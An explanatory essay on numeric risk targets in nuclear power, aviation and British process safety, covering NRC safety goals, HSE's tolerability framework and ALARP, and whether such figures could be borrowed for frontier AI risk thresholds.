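# Numeric risk targets in nuclear power, aviation and process safety, and their use for frontier AI

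## What a numeric risk target is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

A numeric risk target is a figure for how often an accident of a given severity may happen. Several hazardous industries have used such figures for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public counts as unacceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite both figures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They encourage frontier AI developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, to start experimenting with similar limits.

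One of the two figures is a rate of equipment failures per hour and the other is an individual's risk of death per year, so anyone who wants to borrow from either industry has to know what its number measures.

### Risk and its units

Safety engineers use "risk" to cover both how likely something is to go wrong and how bad it would be if it did, whereas "risky" in ordinary speech can mean either one. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), a guide for the general public from Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes risk as "the chance and the consequences taken together". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates this with a skydiver and a unicyclist. It rates the skydiver's risk as moderate because his parachute will very probably open, but he may die if it does not. The unicyclist's risk is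 low because he falls off all the time but lands on his feet.

The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out a more formal definition, given by Kaplan and Garrick in 1981. Risk is a set of triplets, R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}, in which each S is a scenario, L its likelihood and X its consequence. The traditional alternative, according to NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, is to multiply likelihood by consequence. This gives a single convenient number, the expected loss, but discards some information. For example, an accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years both have an expected loss of one death a year.

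Risk also differs from hazard. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as a thing's inherent potential to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will hurt someone in a specified way. A flammable liquid is a hazard wherever it is, but the risk it poses depends on the quantity, the tank and the people nearby.

Very small chances are hard to picture, so HSE gave some British averages of the time. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 100 for someone who went solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend, 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million from lightning. A pound of sugar holds about a million grains, so the chance of picking out one particular grain is about one in a million.

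Most targets are frequencies, meaning the expected number of events per year, per hour of operation, or per aircraft or reactor. The unit matters as much as the number, because the same level of safety gives a different number in each unit. For example, the aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour equals 3,000 × 10⁻⁹, or three in a million, per year for an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year. A fleet of 10,000 such airliners flies 30 million hours a year, so the same standard permits 0.03 events a year across the fleet, or about one every 33 years.

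A frequency is also different from a probability. If events occur independently at a steady rate f, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−ft). This is almost equal to ft when ft is small, but well below ft when ft is large. Over 50 years, the expected number of events in the imaginary fleet is 1.5, while the chance of at least one is about 78 per cent.

### What a target covers and how firmly it binds

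Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular or typical person. HSE usually calculates it for a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives at the site fence all year round. Societal risk is the chance of "large numbers of people being killed in one go", whoever they are. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major accidents at hazardous sites, quotes this wording.

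Two sites can pose the same risk to each neighbour even though an accident at one would kill far more people. Suppose a chemical tank stands beside a farm and an identical one beside a town, each bursts on average once in a million years, and the release kills everyone within a kilometre. Every neighbour then has the same individual risk, one in a million a year, but a burst would kill five people at the farm and 5,000 in the town. Regulators who care about this difference often draw an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

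Individual risk alone is a poor guide for a technology whose worst accidents might reach people everywhere. A yearly risk of death of one in a million for each person on Earth could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies at once.

Targets also differ in legal force. A company must not exceed a limit, whereas missing a goal does not by itself break a rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes legally binding objectives from aspirational ones. People outside an industry can easily mistake one for the other. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, write that US reactor operators must demonstrate a core damage frequency (the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that badly damage the fuel) below one in 10,000. But the NRC guidance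 that Koessler and colleagues quote describes the agency's safety goals as an aid to its own judgment on whether plants need new general requirements. An AI regulator that copied the number would need to decide whether it was a limit or a goal.

Targets also differ in whether they cover a whole system or one part of it. Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box* that aviation engineers give each aircraft function a permitted failure probability based on how critical it is. For flight control, the limit is one in a billion per hour. If an aircraft had twenty such functions, each exactly at its limit and each able to bring the aircraft down alone, the probability of losing the aircraft would be about one in 50 million per hour, excluding bad weather and pilot error.

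### Probabilistic risk assessment

The accidents that these targets cover should be too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting past cases, so they calculate it using a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The analyst specifies the outcome to prevent, lists the events that could start a sequence leading to it, and multiplies the frequency of each starting event by the probability that every safeguard in its path fails. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that its backup generators fail one time in 100, and that the operators then fail to restore power in time on one occasion in 50. This sequence has a frequency of 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/50 per year, or once in 100,000 years. Adding the frequencies of all such sequences gives the estimate for the plant. The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes into account what has already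 gone wrong. For example, a flood that cuts the power line may also disable the generators, which would make their probability of failure much higher than one in 100.

For nuclear plants, NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* distinguishes three levels of analysis. Level 1 follows accidents as far as damage to the reactor core, Level 2 continues to the release of radioactivity, and Level 3 to the harm outside the plant. The first full-scope use of the technique was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC dates to October 1975. By tracing every accident sequence, an analyst also learns which safeguards the plant relies on most, and some engineers value that knowledge more than the final risk number.

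### Why researchers propose numeric targets for AI

Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards, instead of stating a level of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, in its framework of April 2025, covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025 is worded more like a statement of risk, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for the expected harm or the severity. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without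 crossing Google DeepMind's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that the phrase "meaningful uplift" in biological weapons thresholds identifies the right concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

The argument against relying on capability alone rests on the difference between hazard and risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capabilities are sources of risk and should be inputs to a risk model, not its output. How much harm a dangerous capability causes depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to do damage and how well their targets have prepared. A capability threshold can therefore be too strict or too lax, and it is hard to tell which without estimating how likely harm is.

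Some developers describe their risk tolerance, the highest level of risk they say they will accept, in terms of marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains this as the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Measuring marginal risk requires a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers choose different ones, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If every company compares its new model with the last release, total risk can grow substantially through increases that each look small.

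California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain part of a numeric risk target. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, the laws require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition puts numbers on severity, but the summary includes no matching number for likelihood.

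This is why researchers have looked to older industries, where they have found existing figures and, in aviation, a model for a public authority that would set an acceptable failure probability for AI. Koessler and colleagues give fairly strong arguments for risk thresholds. A risk threshold refers to the harm itself instead of a proxy. It can express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so that a developer does not spend heavily on one danger and neglect a worse one. It also commits a company to a limit before the results come in, when the company has less reason to persuade itself that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

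"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide whether to release a model. Its main concern about relying on risk thresholds directly is that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. A fixed threshold may even make the estimates worse, because a company that needs a low number has a reason to produce one. Under this proposal, the risk threshold would mostly affect release decisions indirectly, but somebody would still have to choose the number.

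Another difficulty is that the statistical tests Levy and Perl want to use treat failures as natural, random occurrences, as aviation does, and are not meant to measure deliberate attacks. This may be good enough for an AI system that misreads a road sign, but many of the worst scenarios for frontier AI involve someone who is trying to cause harm and will try something else if the first attempt fails.

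### Five questions about any risk target

A figure is worth borrowing only if the reasons for it still hold in the new setting, and the figure alone does not reveal those reasons. Five questions help to recover them:

1. Who chose the number?
2. What did they derive it from?
3. In what unit did they state it?
4. What evidence can show that a system meets it?
5. What force does it have?

Who sets a risk target matters because the target determines how much danger some people may impose on others. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, while AI companies have largely governed themselves. HSE, by contrast, held that the final judgment belongs to the people who bear the risk, with the best technical advice available to them.

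The way a numeric risk target is derived is the most likely obstacle to applying it to AI. A regulator might base a target on the accident rate an industry has already achieved, the dangers people accept in the rest of their lives, or the cost of improving safety. A target based on an older technology's accident record transfers poorly to frontier AI, which has hardly any record.

AI has no obvious counterpart to the flight hour, so the unit for a risk target is an open choice. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm per year, while Koessler and colleagues give the example of a percentage-point rise in the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage. The total risk allowed would also vary greatly depending on whether the target applied to each model, each company or the whole industry.

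Counts of past accidents are stronger evidence than calculations from tested components, which are stronger than a panel's best guess. HSE proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, such as those that involve deaths, even though it had more data than any AI regulator has now.

A numeric risk target can be anything from a condition that a company must meet before it may operate to a statement in a policy paper. In 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They may define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

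## Reactor safety goals in the United States

The United States had nuclear power plants for more than two decades before its regulator set a numeric safety goal for them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, early regulators had no way to calculate how likely an accident was, and they did not directly address how safe was safe enough. They assumed pessimistic versions of a few hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection against them, an approach known as defence in depth.

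### One accident per million reactor-years

In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once per million reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). They counted an accident as serious if it exposed people to more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) over the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, gave Congress the same figure. But according to the NRC, the committee defined a serious accident as one with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. A dose of 25 rem need not kill anyone, so the committee was allowing far more harm at the same frequency.

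Neither suggestion became policy. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Within two months the ACRS recommended that the NRC consider numeric safety goals. It conceded that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numeric goals would be a yardstick for that judgment. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry urged the agency to explain its safety philosophy more clearly, and the NRC made a safety policy statement one of the tasks in its 1980 action plan.

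### Four proposals

The ACRS proposed a trial set of goals in October 1980. For most risks it gave two numbers, an upper limit beyond which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower goal to aim for. Its goal for large-scale melting of the fuel was a chance of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The committee chose not to rely on a much lower figure because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate one with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures. It also proposed a separate limit on the chance that melted fuel would lead to a large release of radioactivity.

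The committee used coal as its comparison for cancer deaths. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than a 1,000-megawatt plant can generate in a year. NRC reports that the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 deaths for a nuclear plant with the same output, and a goal of fewer than two. The committee also wanted plants that met the limits to keep making improvements that cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted or $5 million per early death averted. Accidents that kill many people at once would get slightly more weight.

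The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, proposed that the most exposed person near a plant should face a risk of death below one in 100,000 a year. It also proposed a limit of 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts of capacity, more than ten times stricter than the committee's goal of two. For serious core damage, it proposed the same limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, but for a different reason. The Forum wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be running. With 200 reactors, one in 10,000 per reactor-year means 0.02 accidents a year, or one every 50 years. The Forum argued that this limit would also spare people near plants some frightening events and reduce the economic risk.

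Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, relied more on the owners' self-interest. A melted core destroys a very expensive plant, so he argued that protecting the investment would often require more safety than protecting the public would. The regulator could then concentrate on features that protect only the public, such as the containment building and a remote site, and check that companies followed good engineering practice. His upper bound for an individual's risk of death was one in 10,000 a year, roughly the level people accept in routine living. His design target was about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. NRC gives this target as both 10⁻⁸ a year and 0.1 deaths per million people a year, which is ten times higher. Either figure leaves a wide margin for errors in the calculation.

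At General Atomic, a reactor company, Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell judged accident frequencies against the expected lifetime of the whole US nuclear programme. An accident with a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year had about an even chance of happening in that time, so designers had to prevent it from injuring the public. At one in 100,000, the chance of no such accident was about 90 per cent, and at one in a million it was 99 per cent. These percentages fit a programme of roughly 7,000 to 10,000 reactor-years, using the formula 1 − e^(−ft) for the chance of at least one accident at frequency f over t reactor-years. A longer programme would have needed lower frequencies to give the same assurance.

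### From proposal to policy

Only the ACRS formally presented its proposal to the Commission, the appointed members who head the NRC. The NRC then held two workshops in 1981, in Palo Alto and Harpers Ferry, where people from industry, universities and public interest groups discussed the ethics and politics of a safety goal as well as the engineering. In February 1982 the Commission published a draft for comment that stated two goals in words and supported them with several numbers. The first goal was that no individual should bear "a significant additional risk to life and health". The second was that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity by viable competing technologies.

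The draft contained the 0.1 per cent rule that is still in force and a core melt guideline of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. It also set a price for extra safety of $1,000 per man-rem averted (a man-rem is one rem received by one person). The Forum had suggested $100 per man-rem, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By that conversion, the Commission was willing to require spending of $10 million per life saved.

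According to NRC, the Commission adopted a revised version in March 1983 for a two-year trial after receiving comments. The Commission barred the staff from using the goals to license plants and excluded sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. During the trial, the staff compared a few past decisions with the results of applying the goals and found that they mostly agreed. This was a fairly weak test because the agreement depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. It also could not show whether the past decisions had been right.

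The Commission approved the final statement in June 1986, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported the cancer limit that month. The statement issued in August kept both qualitative goals and the two numerical health targets, but dropped the core melt figure and the price per man-rem.

### How 0.1 per cent becomes a number

The two numbers that survived are the quantitative health objectives, the NRC's numeric aims for the risk of death that a plant adds for people nearby:

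- For an average individual within one mile of the site boundary, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

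The Commission fixed a fraction and left the rest to mortality statistics. In its guidance for advanced reactors, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, translates the two objectives into yearly risks of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, as NRC reports. Dividing each by 0.001 gives the background rates behind them, about five accidental deaths per 10,000 people a year and two cancer deaths per 1,000. The derivation is then:

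- Early death: 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in 2 million.
- Cancer death: 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one in 500,000.

This calculation does not depend on how reactors work or how often they have failed. A regulator could therefore apply the same fraction to a technology with no accident record, but it would still need a way to show that the technology met the resulting target.

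### Core damage and large early release

To check a plant against the health objectives directly, an analyst has to trace every accident from the reactor to the people outside, accounting for the weather and the evacuation. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a staff paper to the Commission, Travers (2000) explains that the staff preferred to stop the calculation earlier because the last stage is the most uncertain and the earlier stages depend on things the plant's owner controls.

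The NRC therefore uses two stand-ins for the health objectives. Core damage frequency should be below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Large early release frequency should be below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and covers accidents in which a lot of radioactivity escapes the containment before the people nearby have evacuated. In lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kadak (2008) shows the two figures as successive steps towards the health objectives.

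A small event tree shows how they connect. Imagine a plant exactly at the core damage figure and a neighbour who lives within a mile of it:

| Step | Chance of this step, given the previous one | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The core is badly damaged | | 1 in 10,000 |
| The containment fails early and a large release follows | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The wind carries the release to the neighbour before she leaves | 1 in 4 | 1 in 400,000 |
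| The dose kills her | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 million |

The NRC has used a one-in-ten chance of containment failure as an objective. The last two chances are invented so that the result equals the early-death objective, but any pair that multiplies to one in 20 or less would meet it. A plant with the same core damage frequency meets the cancer objective if each core damage accident gives the average person within ten miles no more than a 2 per cent chance of fatal cancer. NRC staff considered the early-death objective harder to meet, so they saw no need for a separate stand-in for the cancer objective.

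The agency took about a decade to settle on early releases as its measure. In 1986 the Commission suggested that the frequency of a "large release" should be below one in a million per reactor-year, but it did not define the term. The staff tried defining it as a release that could kill at least one person outside the plant, and in 1993 they concluded that this would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. For example, if 1,000 people live within a mile and a one-in-a-million release kills one of them, their average risk is one in a billion a year, or 1/500 of the early-death objective. The Commission let the staff abandon the definition. Two years later the Electric Power Research Institute introduced large early release frequency, and in 1997 the NRC's staff proposed a value of one in 100,000 per reactor-year, which they calculated from existing risk assessments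 as the level needed to meet the early-death objective.

The core damage figure can also be stricter than the health objectives, and Travers warns that this could be true for most plants. If a plant's containment let only one core damage accident in 100 lead to a large early release, the plant could have a core damage accident once in 1,000 years and still meet the large early release figure. But a fleet of 100 such plants would have one every ten years on average. The Commission argued in 1986 for preventing these accidents even if nobody outside the plant dies, because they can force evacuations, contaminate property and destroy confidence in nuclear power.

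The well-known figure of one in 10,000 is not in the policy statement. The Commission called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990. In 2000 the staff proposed adding both stand-in figures to the statement, but industry representatives objected that making them fundamental goals would create a new and much more conservative standard. The Commission declined to issue the revised text in 2001. According to the NRC, the statement was still in its 1986 form in August 2025.

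### Goals, limits and adequate protection

A plant does not break a rule just by having a core damage frequency above one in 10,000. Travers describes the safety goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain".

The Commission's main reason, which it gave in 1990, was that although a sample of risk assessments suggested that plants were already safer than the health objectives required, the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The legal duty is adequate protection, which the NRC judges plant by plant. The NRC presumes that protection is adequate if a plant complies with its regulations, but it can demand more if it discovers a new hazard or finds that a known one is much more likely than it had believed.

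The goals still influence the regulations. The ACRS argued in 1989 that the NRC should judge its rules by whether the plants built under them, taken as a class, meet the goals. The Commission agreed that its staff should consider the goals whenever they write or revise a rule, but it saw no need for a formal link between the goals and adequate protection.

The difference matters most when the NRC wants to change a plant that already has a licence. Travers sets out three cases under the agency's backfit rule, which governs such changes:

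- If adequate protection requires the change, the NRC must impose it.
- If protection is already adequate, the NRC may impose a change that substantially increases safety and justifies its cost.
- If the change passes neither test, the NRC may not impose it.

The goals help the staff decide where the second case ends. They therefore limit the regulator as well as the companies, because the NRC has little ground to demand more of a plant that is already safe enough. In its guidelines, the agency treats a cut in core damage frequency of at least one in 10,000 per reactor-year as clearly substantial. A plant whose frequency is already one in 10,000 could achieve such a cut only by eliminating the risk of core damage, so for most plants the case for a change depends on smaller improvements and more judgment.

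In 1998 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested a more explicit structure, with an upper risk limit that would trigger immediate action if exceeded and a lower goal below which no action would be needed. The NRC staff replied that the backfit rule already created similar regions. But the existing upper boundary is "adequate protection", which has no numerical definition, and the staff wanted more experience with risk calculations before trying to set one.

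Owners also ask to make changes, some of which raise a plant's risk slightly, such as testing a pump less often. The NRC judges these requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998. As Kadak summarises the guide, a change must comply with the regulations, preserve defence in depth, maintain safety margins and raise risk only slightly, if at all, and the owner must monitor the results. The NRC describes a 1997 staff proposal that an owner whose plant exceeds one in 10,000 for core damage or one in 100,000 for large early release should propose only changes that do not increase that risk. An owner whose plant is below these stand-ins therefore has more freedom to make changes.

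For new reactors, the goals have become more like limits. In 1990 the Commission praised manufacturers and utilities for aiming at a core damage frequency of one in 100,000, but refused to base new requirements on that aim. In 2020 it wrote that its policy on the safety goals provides "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors". That year the NRC also endorsed, for optional use, the Nuclear Energy Institute's method for advanced designs, under which the average risks "shall not exceed" the two health figures.

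### Objections to the 0.1 per cent

The obvious objection to the 0.1 per cent fraction is that the Commission could have chosen another. The Forum's limit for an individual was 20 times higher than the early-death figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and Starr's upper bound was 200 times higher, though his design target was well below that figure. The Commission replied that 0.1 per cent is low enough for people who live or work near a plant to have no special concern about it, and that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. This is a reasonable defence of a low number, but it does not justify choosing 0.1 per cent over 0.05 or 0.5. Oddly, using a fraction also means that the permitted risk from reactors would double if accidental deaths in general doubled.

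The Commission's definition of a neighbour is harder to defend. For early deaths, it counted people within one mile of a plant because, it said, they face the greatest danger. For cancer, the 1983 version averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final statement reduced this to ten miles. Travers explains that the smaller circle is stricter, because a wide circle includes many people who would receive small doses, which lowers the average.

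Even so, an average individual risk does not show the total number of expected deaths. If each neighbour's cancer risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a plant with 10,000 neighbours has an expected 0.02 deaths a year and a plant with a million has two, yet both meet the objective. The ACRS pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective was really a goal for individual risk, since it did not account for how many people an accident affected. Travers concedes that the goals do not directly consider overall societal risk, but he defends the comparison with other risks as what the Commission intended.

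This boundary would be a serious problem for anyone who applied the rule to frontier AI, which has no site fence.

The health objectives also leave out contaminated land. After a large release, much of the population's radiation dose comes from the ground and from food, so the authorities can reduce it by moving people away and closing farmland. An accident could therefore cause few deaths but still force people to leave a whole region. Travers recommended against a numeric goal for land because the models that predicted contamination far from a plant had significant weaknesses. The Fukushima accident of 2011 reopened the question, and the ACRS supported exploring a change to the framework. According to the NRC, the Commission chose in 2013 to update its cost-benefit guidance instead. It said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection of health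 and safety.

Some critics also worried about how the agency would use the numbers. At a public workshop in 1999, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said that revised goals might be used to relax the rules and doubted that the risk assessments were valid. The worry has some basis, since Regulatory Guide 1.174 lets owners use such assessments to justify small increases in risk. The guide's other conditions are the main protection against owners who rely on optimistic calculations.

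### Goals in other countries

By 2018 South Korea had adopted the same 0.1 per cent rule for early deaths and cancer, with subsidiary targets for the frequencies of core damage and large early releases. Japan used an absolute figure of one in a million per reactor-year for both kinds of death, twice the American figure for early deaths and half the American figure for cancer deaths. Finland set targets for radiation dose and the release of caesium-137, a long-lived contaminant. Sweden's goals covered early deaths and long-term ground contamination, with a large release frequency of one in 10 million a year.

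## Britain's tolerability of risk framework and ALARP

British law requires employers to keep reducing risk until they can show that the next measure is not worth its cost, under a test that deliberately favours safety. In the United States, by contrast, the regulator must justify the cost of making a reactor safer if it already provides adequate protection. Engineers and regulators call the British duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", and it applies to factories and farms as well as reactors. The test is about forty years older than the numeric risk levels now used with it.

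### From a coal mine to a national framework

In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner killed when the side of an unsupported underground roadway gave way. The law excused a mine owner if preventing such an accident was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and had a defence only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

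Parliament used similar words in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In court, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, treats the Act's wording and ALARP as the same test and traces its meaning to Edwards.

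Neither the court nor Parliament put a figure on tolerable risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) traces the numbers to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power stations. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and revised them in 1992. In 2001, after a discussion document drew more than 150 responses, HSE published *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which extended the framework to every industry it regulated.

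HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions. Many companies wanted to copy the method, and HSE warned them to allow for the fact that a regulator uses it in a different context. Unlike ALARP, the framework is policy rather than law.

### The three regions

The framework divides risks into three regions according to an individual's yearly chance of death:

| Region | Workers | Public | What the employer has to do |
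|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Follow good practice and take any obvious, cheap precautions |

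HSE uses "tolerable" for a risk that society will live with in return for some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. The term does not mean "acceptable", and some of the people exposed may still object.

HSE based the upper line for workers on the existing death rate in high-risk groups in industries such as mining, and judged that no large group should face more than that. For the public it divided the figure by ten, because people who live near a plant have the risk imposed on them. The result, one in 10,000, was close to the average person's yearly risk of dying in a road accident at the time. HSE set the lower line for both groups at one in a million, a figure already used in other fields, because such a risk adds very little to the dangers of ordinary life.

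Only the first of these lines comes from an industry's accident record, and it is lenient. A worker who spent 40 years at the limit would have about a 4 per cent chance of being killed by the job. The line for the public is set ten times lower than the one for workers. That factor could as easily have been five or twenty, although the comparison with road deaths gives the line some independent support.

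The lines also leave a lot undecided. For workers, the upper limit of the tolerable region is 1,000 times the lower limit, so most serious industrial hazards fall inside it and the employer has to apply the ALARP test. HSE says public concern about a hazard often matters more than individual risk in deciding whether it is unacceptable. HSE also has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people.

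### Working an ALARP test

HSE's guidance for chemical sites reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator lists the further measures available and adopts each reasonable one unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose that 20 people work beside a machine that gives each of them a one in 10,000 chance of death a year. A new guard would reduce this to one in 20,000 and would last for 25 years. The calculation is:

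- Reduction in each worker's yearly risk: 1/10,000 − 1/20,000 = 1/20,000.
- Deaths averted: 20 × 25 × 1/20,000 = 0.025.
- Value of the benefit, at £1.65 million per death averted: 0.025 × £1.65 million = £41,250.
- Most the employer must spend, if the disproportion factor is 10: £412,500.

The £1.65 million figure comes from HSE's guidance and is for 2008. Inflation alone would raise it to more than £2.5 million today, and the spending limit to more than £600,000. The calculation also leaves out injuries, plant damage and higher insurance premiums. Including them would strengthen the case for the guard.

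The disproportion factor is the number of pounds an employer must be willing to spend for each pound of benefit. HSE assumed that the factor should be at least 1 in the tolerable region, since a lower figure would be biased against safety, and should rise with the risk. HSE mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum but conceded that how the factor changes with risk was "still unclear". Fingleton finds that in nuclear practice the factor is 10 at the upper line and 1 at the lower.

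This uncertainty can determine whether an employer must pay for a safety measure. A risk of one in 10,000 is one tenfold step below the upper line for workers and two above the lower line. If the factor falls from 10 to 1 by the same amount at each step, it is 7 for this machine and the employer must spend up to about £289,000. If it falls by the same proportion at each step, it is about 4.6 and the limit is about £191,000. A guard that costs £240,000 is therefore compulsory under the first calculation but optional under the second, and HSE does not specify in its guidance which one to use.

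### The role of good practice

Most employers never do this calculation. Whatever a risk estimate shows, HSE starts by expecting their precautions to at least match relevant good practice, meaning the established standards for controlling a particular hazard. It asks for further risk assessment if no good practice exists or it considers the existing practice inadequate. When a risk is in the broadly acceptable region, an operator can usually make its case by showing that it follows up-to-date codes that fit its operations. Fingleton finds that even in the nuclear industry, a large majority of ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments.

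This makes the law workable, because a small firm can install the standard guard without calculating anyone's risk of death, and an inspector can check that it is there. But the framework then depends on an industry having accumulated good practice. Frontier AI developers have had little time to accumulate it, so an AI regulator that adopted ALARP would need to rely much more on risk estimates.

Good practice can also become stricter without any increase in risk. If the newest plant has an extra safeguard, inspectors may come to expect it everywhere. Fingleton's example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, an established design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. It keeps spent fuel in a pool on an upper floor, and some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, had a rule against lifting loads more than 30 centimetres. One proposed alternative was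 a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense.

Companies contribute to the problem because agreeing to another safeguard often seems easier than arguing against it. The same reactor design gained extra air filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for simpler earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million.

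### From a risk of death to a radiation dose

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety regulation from HSE, has used the framework to set nine numerical targets. They appear in its Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance its inspectors use to judge a company's safety case. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, which marks the edge of the unacceptable region, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which ONR does not consider further scrutiny a good use of its time.

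The objective for the public's exposure during normal operation follows from the one-in-a-million line and the linear no-threshold model. Under this model, the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small, by 5 per cent per sievert. Dividing one in a million a year by 5 per cent per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year.

By the same conversion, the legal dose limit for workers of 20 millisieverts a year corresponds to a risk of one in 1,000, equal to the framework's upper line for workers. The limit for the public of 1 millisievert a year corresponds to a risk of one in 20,000, half the upper line for the public.

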